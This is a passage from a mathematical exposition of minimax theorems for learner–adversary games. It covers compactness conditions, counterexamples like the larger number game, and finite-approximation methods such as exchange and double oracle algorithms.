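$$\sup_F V_F\;\le\;\underline V\;\le\;\overline V.$$

If we can also show that $\overline V\le\sup_F V_F$, all three are equal.

### One mixture for every input

Suppose $V_F\le v$ for every finite $F$. For each input $x$ and each $\varepsilon>0$, consider the set of mixtures that do nearly well enough on $x$:

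$$K_{x,\varepsilon}=\{\,Q:\ \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x)\le v+\varepsilon\,\}.$$

A mixture that belongs to all of these sets is the guarantee we want. The argument that one exists has four steps.

1. Any finite number of the sets have a common point. Let $F$ contain the inputs that occur in them and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest of their margins. Since $V_F\le v$, some mixture has expected loss at most $v+\varepsilon$ on all of $F$, so it belongs to each set.
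2. Assume that expected loss is *lower semicontinuous* in $Q$. This means that if mixtures with expected loss at most $c$ on $x$ converge to a mixture $Q$, then $Q$ also has expected loss at most $c$ on $x$. The loss may drop suddenly in the limit, but it can't jump up. Each $K_{x,\varepsilon}$ is then closed.
3. Assume that the learner's mixtures form a *compact* space. In such a space, closed sets have a common point whenever every finite number of them do. So some mixture $Q^*$ belongs to every $K_{x,\varepsilon}$.
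4. On each input, $Q^*$ has expected loss at most $v+\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, and therefore at most $v$.

The margin has disappeared, and with $v=\sup_F V_F$ the mixture $Q^*$ is the best the learner can have.

Only the learner's set $H$ has to be compact. The input set $X$ can be uncountable and needs no notion of distance, and the loss can change abruptly from one input to the next. This is convenient because developers choose $H$ but have little control over what an attacker sends. However, the bound must hold for every finite $F$, so checking a few thousand of these sets is not enough to apply the argument.

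If $H$ is finite, the mixtures are lists of probabilities that form a closed, bounded set in finite-dimensional space, so the set is compact. A more useful case is a network whose weights lie in a closed box, say between $-10$ and $10$, and whose loss on each input is continuous in the weights. Mixtures converge *weakly* to $Q$ if the average of every bounded continuous function of the weights converges to its average under $Q$. Holzman uses a consequence of Prokhorov's theorem, that every sequence of probability distributions on a compact metric space has a weakly convergent subsequence. The set of mixtures over the box is therefore compact, and the expected loss on each input is continuous in the mixture because the loss is continuous in the weights. So for such a network, a bound on every $V_F$ gives a guarantee on all inputs.

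### The larger number game

Wald's game, in which the larger integer wins, shows how the argument can fail. If ties go to the learner, every $V_F$ is 0 because the learner can name the largest member of $F$. But the inf-sup value is 1. If the learner draws uniformly from 1 to 1,000, for example, its expected loss is 1 on every input above 1,000.

With $v=0$, the set $K_{x,\varepsilon}$ consists of the mixtures that put at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their weight on integers $\geq x$. Any finite number of these sets have a common point. When $\varepsilon<1$, no mixture lies in all of them, because the weight that a mixture puts on integers $\geq x$ shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. The set of mixtures is not compact. If the learner names 1 for certain, then 2, then 3 and so on, the weight moves past every integer, so no subsequence converges to a mixture.

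Adding a hypothesis "$\infty$" that beats every integer makes both values 0, because the learner can name $\infty$. The integers together with their limit $\infty$ form a compact set, and the loss of $\infty$ on each input is the limit of the losses of the integers. Whether such a hypothesis exists depends on the problem. Suppose hypothesis $h$ is a table of answers to all questions of up to $h$ characters. Then $\infty$ is a method that answers questions of any length, and having all the tables doesn't give the learner such a method.

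Giving the *adversary* an extra input that beats every integer also closes the gap, as Holzman remarks, but both values are then 1. So a zero duality gap helps the learner only if the sup-inf value is low.

Compactness alone is not enough. Rakhlin adapts the game to the interval $[0,1]$, where each player picks a real number and the larger one wins, except that a player who picks 1 loses, or ties if both pick 1. The interval and the set of distributions on it are both compact, but the players are in the same position as before. Against any fixed input below 1, the learner's loss is 0 as its number approaches 1 but jumps to 1 when its number equals 1, and lower semicontinuity would rule out this jump.

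The same can happen with an ordinary-looking classifier. Let the inputs be the numbers $x$ in $(0,1]$, all with the correct label "positive". The learner picks a weight $w$ in $[0,1]$ and classifies $x$ as positive if the score $w(x-w)$ is above zero. A positive $w$ is right only on inputs larger than $w$. For any finite set $F$, some positive $w$ is smaller than every input in $F$, so $V_F = 0$. But $w=0$ gives every input a score of zero, which counts as negative. The error probability of any mixture over $w$ therefore approaches 1 as $x$ approaches 0, and the inf-sup value is 1. If a score of zero counted as positive, the loss would be lower semicontinuous and $w=0$ would be right everywhere.

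We could instead make the loss continuous, for instance by setting it to 1 minus the score, or to 1 when the score is negative. The compactness argument then applies, but the difficulty now appears in finite games, even with a single input, instead of only in the limit. On the input $x=0.1$, the highest possible score is 0.0025, at $w=0.05$, so the loss is at least 0.9975.

### What the conditions in Fan's and Sion's theorems do

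General minimax theorems replace expected loss by any function $f(Q,P)$ that the learner wants to make small and the adversary large. The best known is in Sion's 1958 paper *On general minimax theorems*. Let $Q$ range over a compact convex set and $P$ over a convex set. Suppose that $f$ is lower semicontinuous and *quasi-convex* in $Q$, which means that for each number $r$ the strategies $Q$ with $f(Q,P)\le r$ form a convex set. Suppose also that $f$ is upper semicontinuous and *quasi-concave* in $P$, the mirror-image conditions. Then

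$$\min_Q\,\sup_P f(Q,P)\;=\;\sup_P\,\min_Q f(Q,P).$$

An appendix to *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), a paper on comparing probability distributions, proves this in the same way as above. Let $r$ be a number above the right-hand side, and let $K_P$ be the set of $Q$ with $f(Q,P)\le r$. Each $K_P$ is closed and non-empty. A point $Q$ common to all of these sets satisfies $f(Q,P)\le r$ for every $P$. By compactness, such a point exists if every finite collection of the sets has a common point.

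This has a short proof for two distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, which uses every condition. Suppose $K_{P_1}$ and $K_{P_2}$ are disjoint, and let $P$ move along the segment from $P_1$ to $P_2$.

- By quasi-concavity in $P$, the value $f(Q,P)$ is never below both $f(Q,P_1)$ and $f(Q,P_2)$. So every member of $K_P$ belongs to $K_{P_1}$ or $K_{P_2}$.
- By quasi-convexity in $Q$, the set $K_P$ is convex and hence in one piece. By lower semicontinuity, $K_{P_1}$ and $K_{P_2}$ are closed. A set in one piece can't be split between two disjoint closed sets, so $K_P$ lies entirely in one of them.
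- Some $Q$ has $f(Q,P)<r$, and by upper semicontinuity in $P$ the same $Q$ still has a value below $r$ when $P$ moves slightly. Neighbouring sets $K_P$ therefore share a point, so they lie on the same side.

So the side never changes along the segment. This contradicts the fact that $K_P$ starts as $K_{P_1}$ and ends as $K_{P_2}$. For more than two distributions, *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* uses Fan's version of the KKM lemma, a result about closed sets that cover a simplex.

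Expected loss is linear in both $Q$ and $P$, so it satisfies the quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity conditions and varies continuously along any segment of distributions. Only compactness and lower semicontinuity on the learner's side need checking. The weaker convexity conditions are useful for objectives that are not linear in the mixture, such as the ratio of an expected cost to an expected score.

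Another generalisation, by Ky Fan, drops the requirement that strategies can be averaged. A loss function is *convexlike* in the learner's strategy if, for any two strategies and any weight $t$, some third strategy has a loss no greater than the weighted average of their losses, whatever the adversary chooses. Fan's theorem needs this property for the learner, its mirror image for the adversary, and again compactness and lower semicontinuity on the learner's side only. If the loss is squared error and $H$ is compact and contains the average of any two of its predictors, the theorem applies to $H$ itself, and the learner does not need to randomise.

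Sion points out that for Fan's class of functions, compactness and semicontinuity are needed only to reduce the problem to a finite-dimensional one. The argument above likewise reduces to the finite theorem, whose proof separates two convex sets and doesn't use continuity of the loss. Semicontinuity matters more for functions that are only quasi-convex and quasi-concave, since even the proof for two distributions relies on it.

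Semicontinuity can be a serious restriction. Game-theoretic probability replaces a fixed random process with a gambler who bets against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Its law of large numbers concerns the event that averages settle down over infinitely many rounds. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) does not obtain an exchange of sup and inf for this law, because the indicator of that event is highly discontinuous. Existing theorems for infinitely many rounds require a finite set of outcomes in each round, and the paper leaves the general case open.

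Versions of the minimax theorem differ in which player's set must be compact. The theorem that Rakhlin quotes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook on prediction requires a compact set for the minimising player, here the learner, whereas Borwein, in *Minimax theorem*, states a version with a compact set for the maximising player. Either condition is enough to exchange the sup and inf, but only compactness of the learner's set also turns bounds on finite sets of inputs into a guarantee for all inputs, as an example with small intervals will show.

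### Passing to the limit in a countable game

When the loss is 0 or 1, one can often check compactness by looking at which hypotheses are right on which inputs. Holzman does this for games with countably many inputs and hypotheses. His player 1 corresponds to the learner here, with loss 1 whenever player 1 loses. The condition on $H$ is that, for any growing sets of inputs $A_1\subset A_2\subset\dots$, if each $A_i$ has a hypothesis that is right on all of it, then some hypothesis is right on all of their union. The larger number game violates this condition with $A_i=\{1,\dots,i\}$, and adding $\infty$ restores it.

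If we number the inputs $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and let the adversary use only the first $n$, hypotheses can differ on these inputs in at most $2^n$ ways, so the game is effectively finite. It has a value $V_n$, a best distribution $P_n$ over inputs and a best mixture $Q_n$ of hypotheses. The adversary gains options as $n$ grows, so $V_n$ never falls. It is also at most 1, so it converges to some $V$.

The adversary's half of the proof uses $P_n$, which the adversary can still play in the full game. Every hypothesis still has expected loss at least $V_n$ against $P_n$, so $\underline V\ge V_n$ for every $n$, and hence $\underline V\ge V$.

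The learner's half takes more work, because $Q_n$ has expected loss at most $V$ on the first $n$ inputs but may do badly on all the rest. Holzman writes each hypothesis as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the hypothesis is right. He then forms a larger set $R$ by adding every sequence that results from changing some of the ones to zeros. The added sequences represent worse hypotheses, so they don't help the learner.

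The set of all sequences of zeros and ones is compact if convergence means that each position eventually stops changing. Its subset $R$ is therefore compact too if it contains the limit of every convergent series of its members. Suppose sequences in $R$ converge to $r$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs where $r$ has a 1. On any finite part of $A$, the sequences far enough along also have ones, so some hypothesis is right on that part. Enlarging the part one input at a time gives a growing chain, and by the condition on $H$ some hypothesis is right on all of $A$, so $r$ belongs to $R$.

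By Prokhorov's theorem, some subsequence of the mixtures $Q_n$ converges weakly to a distribution on $R$. The indicator that a sequence has a 1 in position $t$ is a continuous function on $R$, so the probability of an error on $x_t$ converges along the subsequence. This probability is at most $V_n$ once $n\ge t$, so its limit is at most $V$.

The limit may still put weight on the sequences that Holzman added, which don't correspond to hypotheses in $H$. The learner therefore replaces each sequence it draws with the first hypothesis, in some fixed numbering of $H$, that is right wherever the sequence has a 1. This adds no errors, so the resulting mixture over $H$ has expected loss at most $V$ on every input. Hence $\overline V\le V\le\underline V$, and the two values are equal.

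The learner has a best mixture in these games, but the adversary may have no best distribution. Suppose the inputs are integers and hypothesis $h_n$ is right only on input $n$. The adversary can force an expected loss of $1-1/N$ by choosing uniformly among $N$ inputs. It can't force a loss of exactly 1, because any distribution over the integers gives some integer $n$ a positive probability, and the learner can choose $h_n$. The learner's best mixture may also be awkward to use. Holzman notes that in some games it must include infinitely many hypotheses, some with irrational probabilities, although finite mixtures with rational probabilities come as close as desired.

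The same proof works for losses anywhere in $[0,1]$. The condition on growing sets then becomes the topological condition that the set of all loss lists, together with every list worse than one of them, contains its limits.

### Distributions that no finite set approximates

The compactness argument uses only finite sets of inputs, while the adversary may have distributions that spread over infinitely many. For countably many inputs this makes no difference, as we can see by truncation. Given such a distribution $P$ and any $\delta>0$, choose a finite set $F$ that carries at least $1-\delta$ of the probability, and let $P_F$ be $P$ conditioned on $F$. Since the loss is at most 1, every hypothesis satisfies

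$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(h,x)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P_F}\,\ell(h,x)+\delta .$$

Taking the infimum over $h$ shows that the adversary gets at most $V_F+\delta$ from $P$. For example, if $P$ gives the inputs probabilities $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \ldots$, the first ten have total probability $1-1/1024$, so dropping the rest lowers the adversary's value by less than 0.001. Because $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the sup-inf value over countable distributions is $\sup_F V_F$.

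The learner can also truncate by dropping all but finitely many hypotheses and rescaling the remaining probabilities, which raises its expected loss by at most $\delta$ on every input at once.

Truncation fails for continuous distributions. Let the inputs be the points of $[0,1]$, and let $H$ contain one hypothesis for each finite set $S$ of points, which is right on $S$ and wrong everywhere else. If the adversary can only use inputs from a finite set $F$, the learner picks the hypothesis with $S=F$, so every $V_F$ is 0. But if the adversary draws its input uniformly from $[0,1]$, each hypothesis is wrong with probability 1, because every finite set has probability zero under this distribution.

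Mixing hypotheses doesn't help the learner. The hypotheses in a countable mixture are together right on at most countably many points, so the adversary can choose a point where all of them are wrong. Even a continuous mixture has average loss 1 when the input is drawn uniformly, so some input has expected loss 1. The inf-sup value is therefore 1.

Which step of the original argument fails in the finite-sets game depends on the distributions we allow the adversary. The inf-sup value is 1 in either case, since the adversary can reply to a known mixture with a single input. If the adversary may use only countable distributions, the sup-inf value is 0, so exchanging sup and inf fails with a duality gap of 1. If it may also use the uniform distribution, the sup-inf value rises to 1 and the gap closes, but the uniform distribution has no good hypothesis. Holzman observes that if the exchange holds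 with countable distributions, it still holds when more general ones are allowed. The finite-sets game shows that the converse is false.

Infinitely many isolated inputs are enough for the learner to fail in this way. Holzman shows that if the set of inputs is countably infinite and each hypothesis is right on only finitely many of them, the learner can't guarantee anything. For any mixture of hypotheses and any $\varepsilon > 0$, finitely many hypotheses carry at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight. Together they are right on only finitely many inputs, so the adversary can choose an input on which they are all wrong and win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

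A variation with intervals shows that the sup and inf can be exchanged even when finite sets of inputs give the wrong value. Let each hypothesis be right on a finite union of open intervals in $[0,1]$ with total length at most 0.1, and wrong elsewhere. Any finite set of $n$ points fits inside $n$ intervals of length $0.1/n$, so every $V_F$ is again 0. But an adversary who draws the input uniformly from $[0,1]$ now forces an expected loss of at least 0.9. The learner can match this by placing a single interval of length 0.1 at random, wrapping it around at the ends, since it then covers each point with probability 0.1. The sup-inf and inf-sup values are therefore both 0.9.

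In this game, the adversary's input set $[0,1]$ is compact and the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input. The exchange of sup and inf therefore follows from a theorem that assumes the maximising player's set is compact. But a learner who solved the game on every finite set of inputs would expect loss 0 and get 0.9.

### When losses are 0 or 1, the larger number game is the only obstacle

The finite-sets game contains the larger number game. If we keep only distinct points $x_1,x_2,\dots$ as inputs and only the hypotheses that are right exactly on $\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ for some $n$, the adversary wins exactly when its index is larger. A game obtained by deleting inputs and hypotheses in this way is called a *subgame*. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) proves that if losses are 0 or 1 and the hypotheses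 have finite VC dimension, the exchange holds in every subgame if and only if no subgame is a copy of the larger number game. The theorem also holds if both players may use only finitely many choices.

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the hypotheses produce every possible labelling. It largely determines how many random examples a learner needs when inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a small VC dimension does not guarantee low loss when an adversary chooses the inputs. For example, let $h_n$ label an integer $x$ "positive" if $x\le n$ and "negative" otherwise. These threshold classifiers have VC dimension 1, because a single integer can get either label, but no threshold labels the larger of two integers positive and the smaller negative. Suppose the correct label of every integer is "positive". Then $h_n$ is right exactly when $x\le n$, which is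 the larger number game, so the duality gap is 1. If the correct labelling is instead one of the thresholds, say $h_5$, the learner can choose it and have loss 0.

Hanneke and colleagues prove the theorem by starting from a game with a positive gap and finding the larger number game inside it. Let $\alpha$ be the sup-inf value and $\beta$ the inf-sup value, so $\alpha<\beta$.

1. The players take turns to choose mixed strategies, each with finitely many choices in it. The learner's next mixture has expected loss at most $\alpha+(\beta-\alpha)/3$ on every input the adversary has used so far. The adversary's next distribution forces expected loss at least $\beta-(\beta-\alpha)/3$ on every hypothesis the learner has used so far. Such strategies exist by the finite theorem, because each player faces only finitely many earlier choices.
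2. Because the VC dimension is finite, a random sample from each strategy can replace the strategy itself, and the size of the sample needn't grow from round to round. It is of order $d/(\beta-\alpha)^2$, where $d$ is a VC dimension.
3. For any two rounds, one can write down two tables of losses: the earlier hypotheses on the later inputs, and the later hypotheses on the earlier inputs. The tables have bounded size and contain only zeros and ones, so there are finitely many possible pairs. By Ramsey's theorem, infinitely many rounds exist such that any two of them give the same pair of tables.
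4. The game on the table with later inputs has a higher value than the game on the table with later hypotheses. So in some cell the first table has a 1 and the second a 0. Taking the hypothesis and the input that belong to this cell from alternate rounds gives a sequence of choices in which the later choice always wins.

This is the larger number game again.

Finite Littlestone dimension is a stronger condition than finite VC dimension. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic online learner when some hypothesis in the class is right throughout. It is about $\log_2 N$ for thresholds on $N$ integers and infinite for thresholds on all integers, since the adversary can play a binary search over an arbitrarily long range. A class with finite Littlestone dimension can't contain the larger number game, so Hanneke and colleagues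 conclude that the exchange holds for it, without assuming compactness. The infimum may still not be achieved. In the three-by-three example extended to infinitely many inputs, each hypothesis $h_n$ is wrong only on input $n$. The uniform mixture of $N$ hypotheses then has expected loss at most $1/N$ everywhere, but no mixture has loss 0 everywhere.

Holzman removed the condition on the VC dimension. For any game with losses 0 and 1, the exchange holds in every subgame if and only if none of them is the larger number game. This covers the finite-sets game, whose VC dimension is infinite, as well as games without a gap that the earlier theorem missed. In one of his examples, the inputs come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. The hypotheses together produce every pattern of right and wrong on each block, and infinitely many of them are wrong on the whole block. The VC dimension is therefore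 infinite, but only finitely many hypotheses are right on any given input, which excludes the larger number game.

His proof again passes to a limit of finite games, but now the limit may involve sequences that no hypothesis in $H$ matches or improves on. He shows that mixtures can replace them. If hypotheses $h_1,h_2,\dots$ converge to a sequence $r$, then on each input where $r$ is right, only finitely many of the $h_i$ are wrong. If the larger number game does not occur, this implies that for any $\varepsilon>0$ some mixture of the $h_i$ errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on every input where $r$ is right. In the extended three-by-three example, the limit is right everywhere, and the uniform mixture of $N$ hypotheses errs with probability at most $1/N$ on every input. In the larger number game, the limit is $\infty$, and no mixture of integers approximates it.

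Searching a game for copies of the larger number game may be hard, so Holzman lists four simpler conditions. Each of them is sufficient by itself, and a finite number of exceptions is harmless:

- each hypothesis is wrong on only finitely many inputs;
- for some number $k$, each hypothesis is right on at most $k$ inputs;
- for some number $k$, at most $k$ hypotheses are wrong on each input;
- on each input, only finitely many hypotheses are right.

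If each hypothesis is right on at most $k$ inputs and there are infinitely many inputs, the sup-inf and inf-sup values are both 1, so exchanging the sup and inf does not help the learner.

A game can contain the larger number game and still have no gap, as happens when $H$ includes $\infty$. The theorem then implies only that deleting some choices would create a gap. The gap can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. In another of Holzman's examples, the inputs form two infinite lists, and each hypothesis is right on the first $n$ inputs of one list and on the $n$th input of the other. Any distribution puts at least half of its weight on one of the lists, and a learner who knows the distribution can choose a hypothesis that is right on nearly all of that weight, so the sup-inf value is 1/2. The inf-sup value is 1 because each hypothesis is right on only finitely many inputs.

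Holzman reports a personal communication from Hanneke that extends the characterisation to losses between 0 and 1. The forbidden pattern is now a larger number game with a margin, in which every loss when the adversary's number is larger is at least some fixed positive amount above every loss when it is not. For example, if $h_n$ has loss 0.2 on inputs up to $n$ and 0.3 on the rest, the sup-inf value is 0.2 and the inf-sup value is 0.3. If instead $h_n$ has loss 0 on inputs up to $n$ and $1/n$ on the rest, the margin shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The learner can then keep its loss below any given positive number by choosing a large enough $n$, whatever input the adversary sends.

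## How many inputs a finite approximation needs

Under the compactness conditions, bounds on $V_F$ for every finite set $F$ give a guarantee for all inputs. In practice the learner solves the game on one such set, and how large it must be depends on what it is used for. If $V_F$ is close to the true value, it approximates the loss the learner can achieve, but the mixture that is optimal on $F$ may still do badly on other inputs.

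A small test game from *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference. The adversary picks $x$ and the learner picks $y$, both between $-1$ and 1, and the loss (which may be negative here) is $5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y$. The value is $-0.48$. The single input $x=0.2$ is enough to find this value, since the loss there is $-0.08-0.4y^2$, which is lowest at $y=1$ and $y=-1$ and equals $-0.48$ at both. But a learner who solves the game on $F=\{0.2\}$ may well play $y=1$ every time, and then the adversary can choose $x=0.75$ for a loss of 0.125. To keep its expected loss at or below $-0.48$ on every input, the learner has to play 1 with probability 0.78 and $-1$ with probability 0.22, but in the game on $F$ every mix of 1 and $-1$ is equally good.

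### A grid over the input space

Suppose that the loss of every hypothesis changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and that every input lies within $\delta$ of some member of $F$. Let $Q$ be a mixture that is optimal on $F$. For any input $x$, let $x'$ be the nearest member of $F$. Then

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x')+L\delta\;\le\;V_F+L\delta .$$

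So $Q$ has expected loss at most $V_F+L\delta$ on every input, and the inf-sup value lies between $V_F$ and $V_F+L\delta$. A grid therefore gives the learner the value to within $L\delta$ and a mixture whose worst-case expected loss is within $L\delta$ of that value, even if $H$ is not compact.

With $L=2$ and a permitted error of 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.025. Each grid point then covers an interval of length 0.05, so 20 points cover $[0,1]$. In $d$ dimensions, if we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm), each point covers a cube of side 0.05 and the grid needs $20^d$ points. That is about $10^{13}$ points in ten dimensions and about $10^{1020}$ for a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

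A cleverer choice of points does not always help. Let the inputs be the points of the ten-dimensional unit cube, and let $H$ contain one hypothesis for each set $S$ of a million points. Its loss on $x$ is twice the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $S$, capped at 1, so again $L=2$. If $F$ has at most a million inputs, the learner can memorise them all by choosing an $S$ that contains $F$, so $V_F=0$. But the inputs within 0.1 of $S$ fill at most $10^6\times 0.2^{10}$, or about a tenth, of the cube. An adversary who draws its input uniformly therefore forces a loss above 0.2 about nine times out of ten, so the true value is at least 0.17.

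The bound fails for 0-1 loss because a classifier's loss jumps from 0 to 1 at its decision boundary. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and have different losses, so no finite $L$ exists. A classifier may therefore be right on all 20 grid points and wrong everywhere between them.

One fix is to replace the 0-1 loss with a continuous upper bound. Suppose the classifier computes a score that is positive when its answer is correct and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs. Let the new loss be 1 for scores of zero or less, 0 for scores of at least 0.1, and linear in between. Any upper bound on this loss also bounds the 0-1 loss. The new loss has Lipschitz constant $L=10$, so an approximation error of 0.05 on $[0,1]$ requires 100 points. It also penalizes correct answers with scores below 0.1, so the value being approximated may be higher.

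### Adding the worst input each time

The adversary's best distribution often uses very few inputs, so most of the grid is unnecessary. The learner can instead start with a few inputs and add others only where its mixture fails. Optimisation researchers developed this idea for *semi-infinite programs*, which have finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. If $H$ is finite, writing a constraint for every input in $X$ turns the learner's linear program into a semi-infinite program. The standard method is due to Blankenship and Falk and is called the exchange method or the cutting-plane method. For the learner, it works as follows.

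1. Solve the game on $F$, which gives $V_F$ and an optimal mixture $Q$.
2. Search all of $X$ for the input on which $Q$ has the highest expected loss, and call that loss $w$.
3. Stop if $w-V_F$ is small enough. Otherwise add the input to $F$ and go back to step 1.

At every stage, $V_F\le\overline V\le w$. The lower bound holds because the adversary has fewer options when restricted to $F$, and the upper bound holds because $Q$ is a mixture the learner could use.

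Suppose an adversary picks a target $x$ in $[0,1]$, a learner guesses a constant $c$ in $[0,1]$, and the loss is $|c-x|$. Starting from $F=\{0\}$, the learner picks $c=0$ and $V_F=0$. The worst input for this guess is $x=1$, where the loss is 1, so the value lies between 0 and 1. Adding this input gives $F=\{0,1\}$. A mixture with average guess $m$ has expected loss $m$ on 0 and $1-m$ on 1, so $V_F=1/2$, which $c=1/2$ achieves. The worst loss of $c=1/2$ over all of $[0,1]$ is also $1/2$, so the bounds meet and the method stops with two inputs. A grid with error 0.05 would have needed ten.

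The two inputs suffice because $|c-x|$ is convex in $x$. The expected loss of any mixture is then convex too, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. For the same reason, a $d$-dimensional cube needs only its $2^d$ corners, or 1,024 inputs for $d=10$.

The upper bound depends on an exact search. Suppose $F=\{0,\,0.4\}$, so the learner picks $c=0.2$ and $V_F=0.2$. A hill-climbing search that starts at $x=0.1$ moves away from $c$, stops at $x=0$ and returns a worst loss of 0.2. The two bounds appear to agree, so the method stops, even though the loss at $x=1$ is 0.8 and the value is 0.5. The lower bound of 0.2 is still correct because it does not involve the search, but the supposed upper bound is only the loss at $x=0$. The lower bound can also be wrong if step 1 is inexact, because a learner who overlooks a better mixture on $F$ will report a $V_F$ that is too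 high.

An approximate search is enough if one can prove a bound on its error. If it always comes within $\eta$ of the worst loss, then $w+\eta$ is an upper bound. Searching a grid of spacing $2\delta$ gives $\eta=L\delta$, and evaluating one fixed mixture on a large grid takes much less computation than solving a game on it. Adam and colleagues search a uniform grid in their one-dimensional experiments, so the bounds they plot are exact only up to the grid's error. Other kinds of approximation are riskier. *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (2019) gives a counterexample to an earlier claim that the lower bounds still converge when the search is approximate in a particular sense.

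The method converges if its searches are exact and the solutions allowed by the initial constraints form a compact set (*Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, 2022). It then either stops at an optimal solution or produces a sequence whose limit points are all optimal.

For a loss with constant $L$ we can also bound the number of rounds. If the worst input $x$ lies within $\delta$ of some member of $F$, then $w\le V_F+L\delta$ by the grid argument. So as long as the gap exceeds $L\delta$, each new input is more than $\delta$ away from all the old ones. With $L=2$ and error 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.025, and at most 40 inputs with this spacing fit into $[0,1]$, and at most $40^{10}$, or about $10^{16}$, into the ten-dimensional cube. This guarantee is worse than the grid's, but the exchange method usually stops much earlier, and we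 can tell when it can stop.

The worst input for the current mixture isn't always the most useful one to add. If we start the guessing game from $F=\{0.4\}$, the method adds 1 and then 0, which makes the input 0.4 unnecessary. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) gives an example where Blankenship and Falk's method needs 27 points before its lower bounds converge, while a method that looks for the point that raises the lower bound most needs only one. Finding that point is a harder optimisation problem. *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (2019) describes a method that keeps the worst points but adds further constraints. It converges quadratically, which means that once the error is small, each round roughly squares it.

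### Adding hypotheses as well as inputs

If $H$ is too large for step 1, the *double oracle* algorithm can build up a finite set of hypotheses in the same way. In each round it solves the small game between the current inputs and the current hypotheses, which gives an adversary's distribution $P$ and a learner's mixture $Q$. It then finds the worst input against $Q$ in all of $X$ and the best hypothesis against $P$ in all of $H$, and adds both to the game.

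The two searches give bounds on $\overline V$. The expected loss of the best hypothesis against $P$ is a lower bound, and the expected loss of $Q$ on the worst input is an upper bound. The value of the small game is not a bound in either direction, because both players lack options. The two bounds hold for any $P$ and $Q$, optimal or not, as *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) points out for strategies on few choices. Someone who distrusts the algorithm can therefore check its result by repeating the two searches. Both searches must be exact, which *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) states as an assumption when it extends the method to more than two players. For a neural network, it is hard to find either the best weights against $P$ or the worst input against $Q$ with certainty.

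Adam and colleagues prove that for continuous losses on compact sets and any $\varepsilon>0$, the algorithm's lower and upper bounds come within $\varepsilon$ of each other after finitely many rounds. The gap may widen between rounds, so it makes sense to keep the best lower and upper bounds found so far. On a wavy test function, the algorithm converged to an adversary's distribution with only four inputs. Fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past moves, was much slower and seemed to approach a continuous distribution with peaks at those four points.

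The number of rounds can nevertheless be enormous, even when the solution is trivial. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a capped version of the larger number game. Both players name a number below $n$, and the larger one scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. Both should name $n-1$. But because of the bonus, the best reply to any mixture is at most one more than the largest number in play, so that largest number rises by at most one per round. With 20-bit numbers, $n$ is about a million. If both starting numbers are in the lower half, which happens a quarter of the time when they are random, the algorithm takes more than half a million rounds. Each extra bit doubles that figure. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice the algorithm tends to converge fast, and that tens or hundreds of rounds have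 produced strong play even in games far too large to enumerate.

### Sampling from an optimal strategy

If the hypotheses or inputs could be chosen perfectly, how many would be enough depends on the logarithm of the number of opposing choices. Althöfer (1994), in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations*, and Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, found this independently.

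Let there be $N$ inputs and let $Q$ be a mixture with expected loss at most $V$ on each of them. Draw $k$ hypotheses independently from $Q$ and consider the mixture that picks one of these $k$ with equal probability. On a fixed input, its expected loss is the average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is at most $V$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average is $V+\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. The expected number of inputs on which this happens is then at most

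$$N\,e^{-2k\varepsilon^2},$$

which is below 1 as soon as $k>\ln(N)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Since the number of bad inputs is a whole number, some draw must have none. For $N=10^6$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this takes 691 hypotheses. With 800, a random draw succeeds at least 88% of the time.

Squaring the number of inputs to $10^{12}$ only doubles the number of hypotheses, to 1,382. Improving accuracy increases the number faster, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. For a thousand inputs and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula also gives 1,382, which is more than the thousand hypotheses that are enough for zero error.

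The argument doesn't require $Q$ to be optimal, so it can replace any mixture with a small one. Some games allow even smaller mixtures. *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015) treats the geometric version of the problem, which is to approximate a point in a convex hull by an average of a few corners. For Euclidean distance, if all the corners lie within $D$ of the origin, the number needed is of order $D^2/\varepsilon^2$ in any dimension. If each hypothesis is wrong on at most $r$ inputs, its vector of losses has Euclidean length at most $\sqrt r$, so on the order of $r/\varepsilon^2$ hypotheses are enough, however many inputs there are.

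The learner needs far fewer hypotheses if it can recognise a right answer. Lipton and Young require only that at least one hypothesis in the set does well on each input. If a mixture is right with probability at least 1/2 on each of a million inputs, the chance that 20 independent draws from it are all wrong on a given input is at most $2^{-20}$. This is slightly less than one in a million, so some set of 20 hypotheses contains a right answer for every input.

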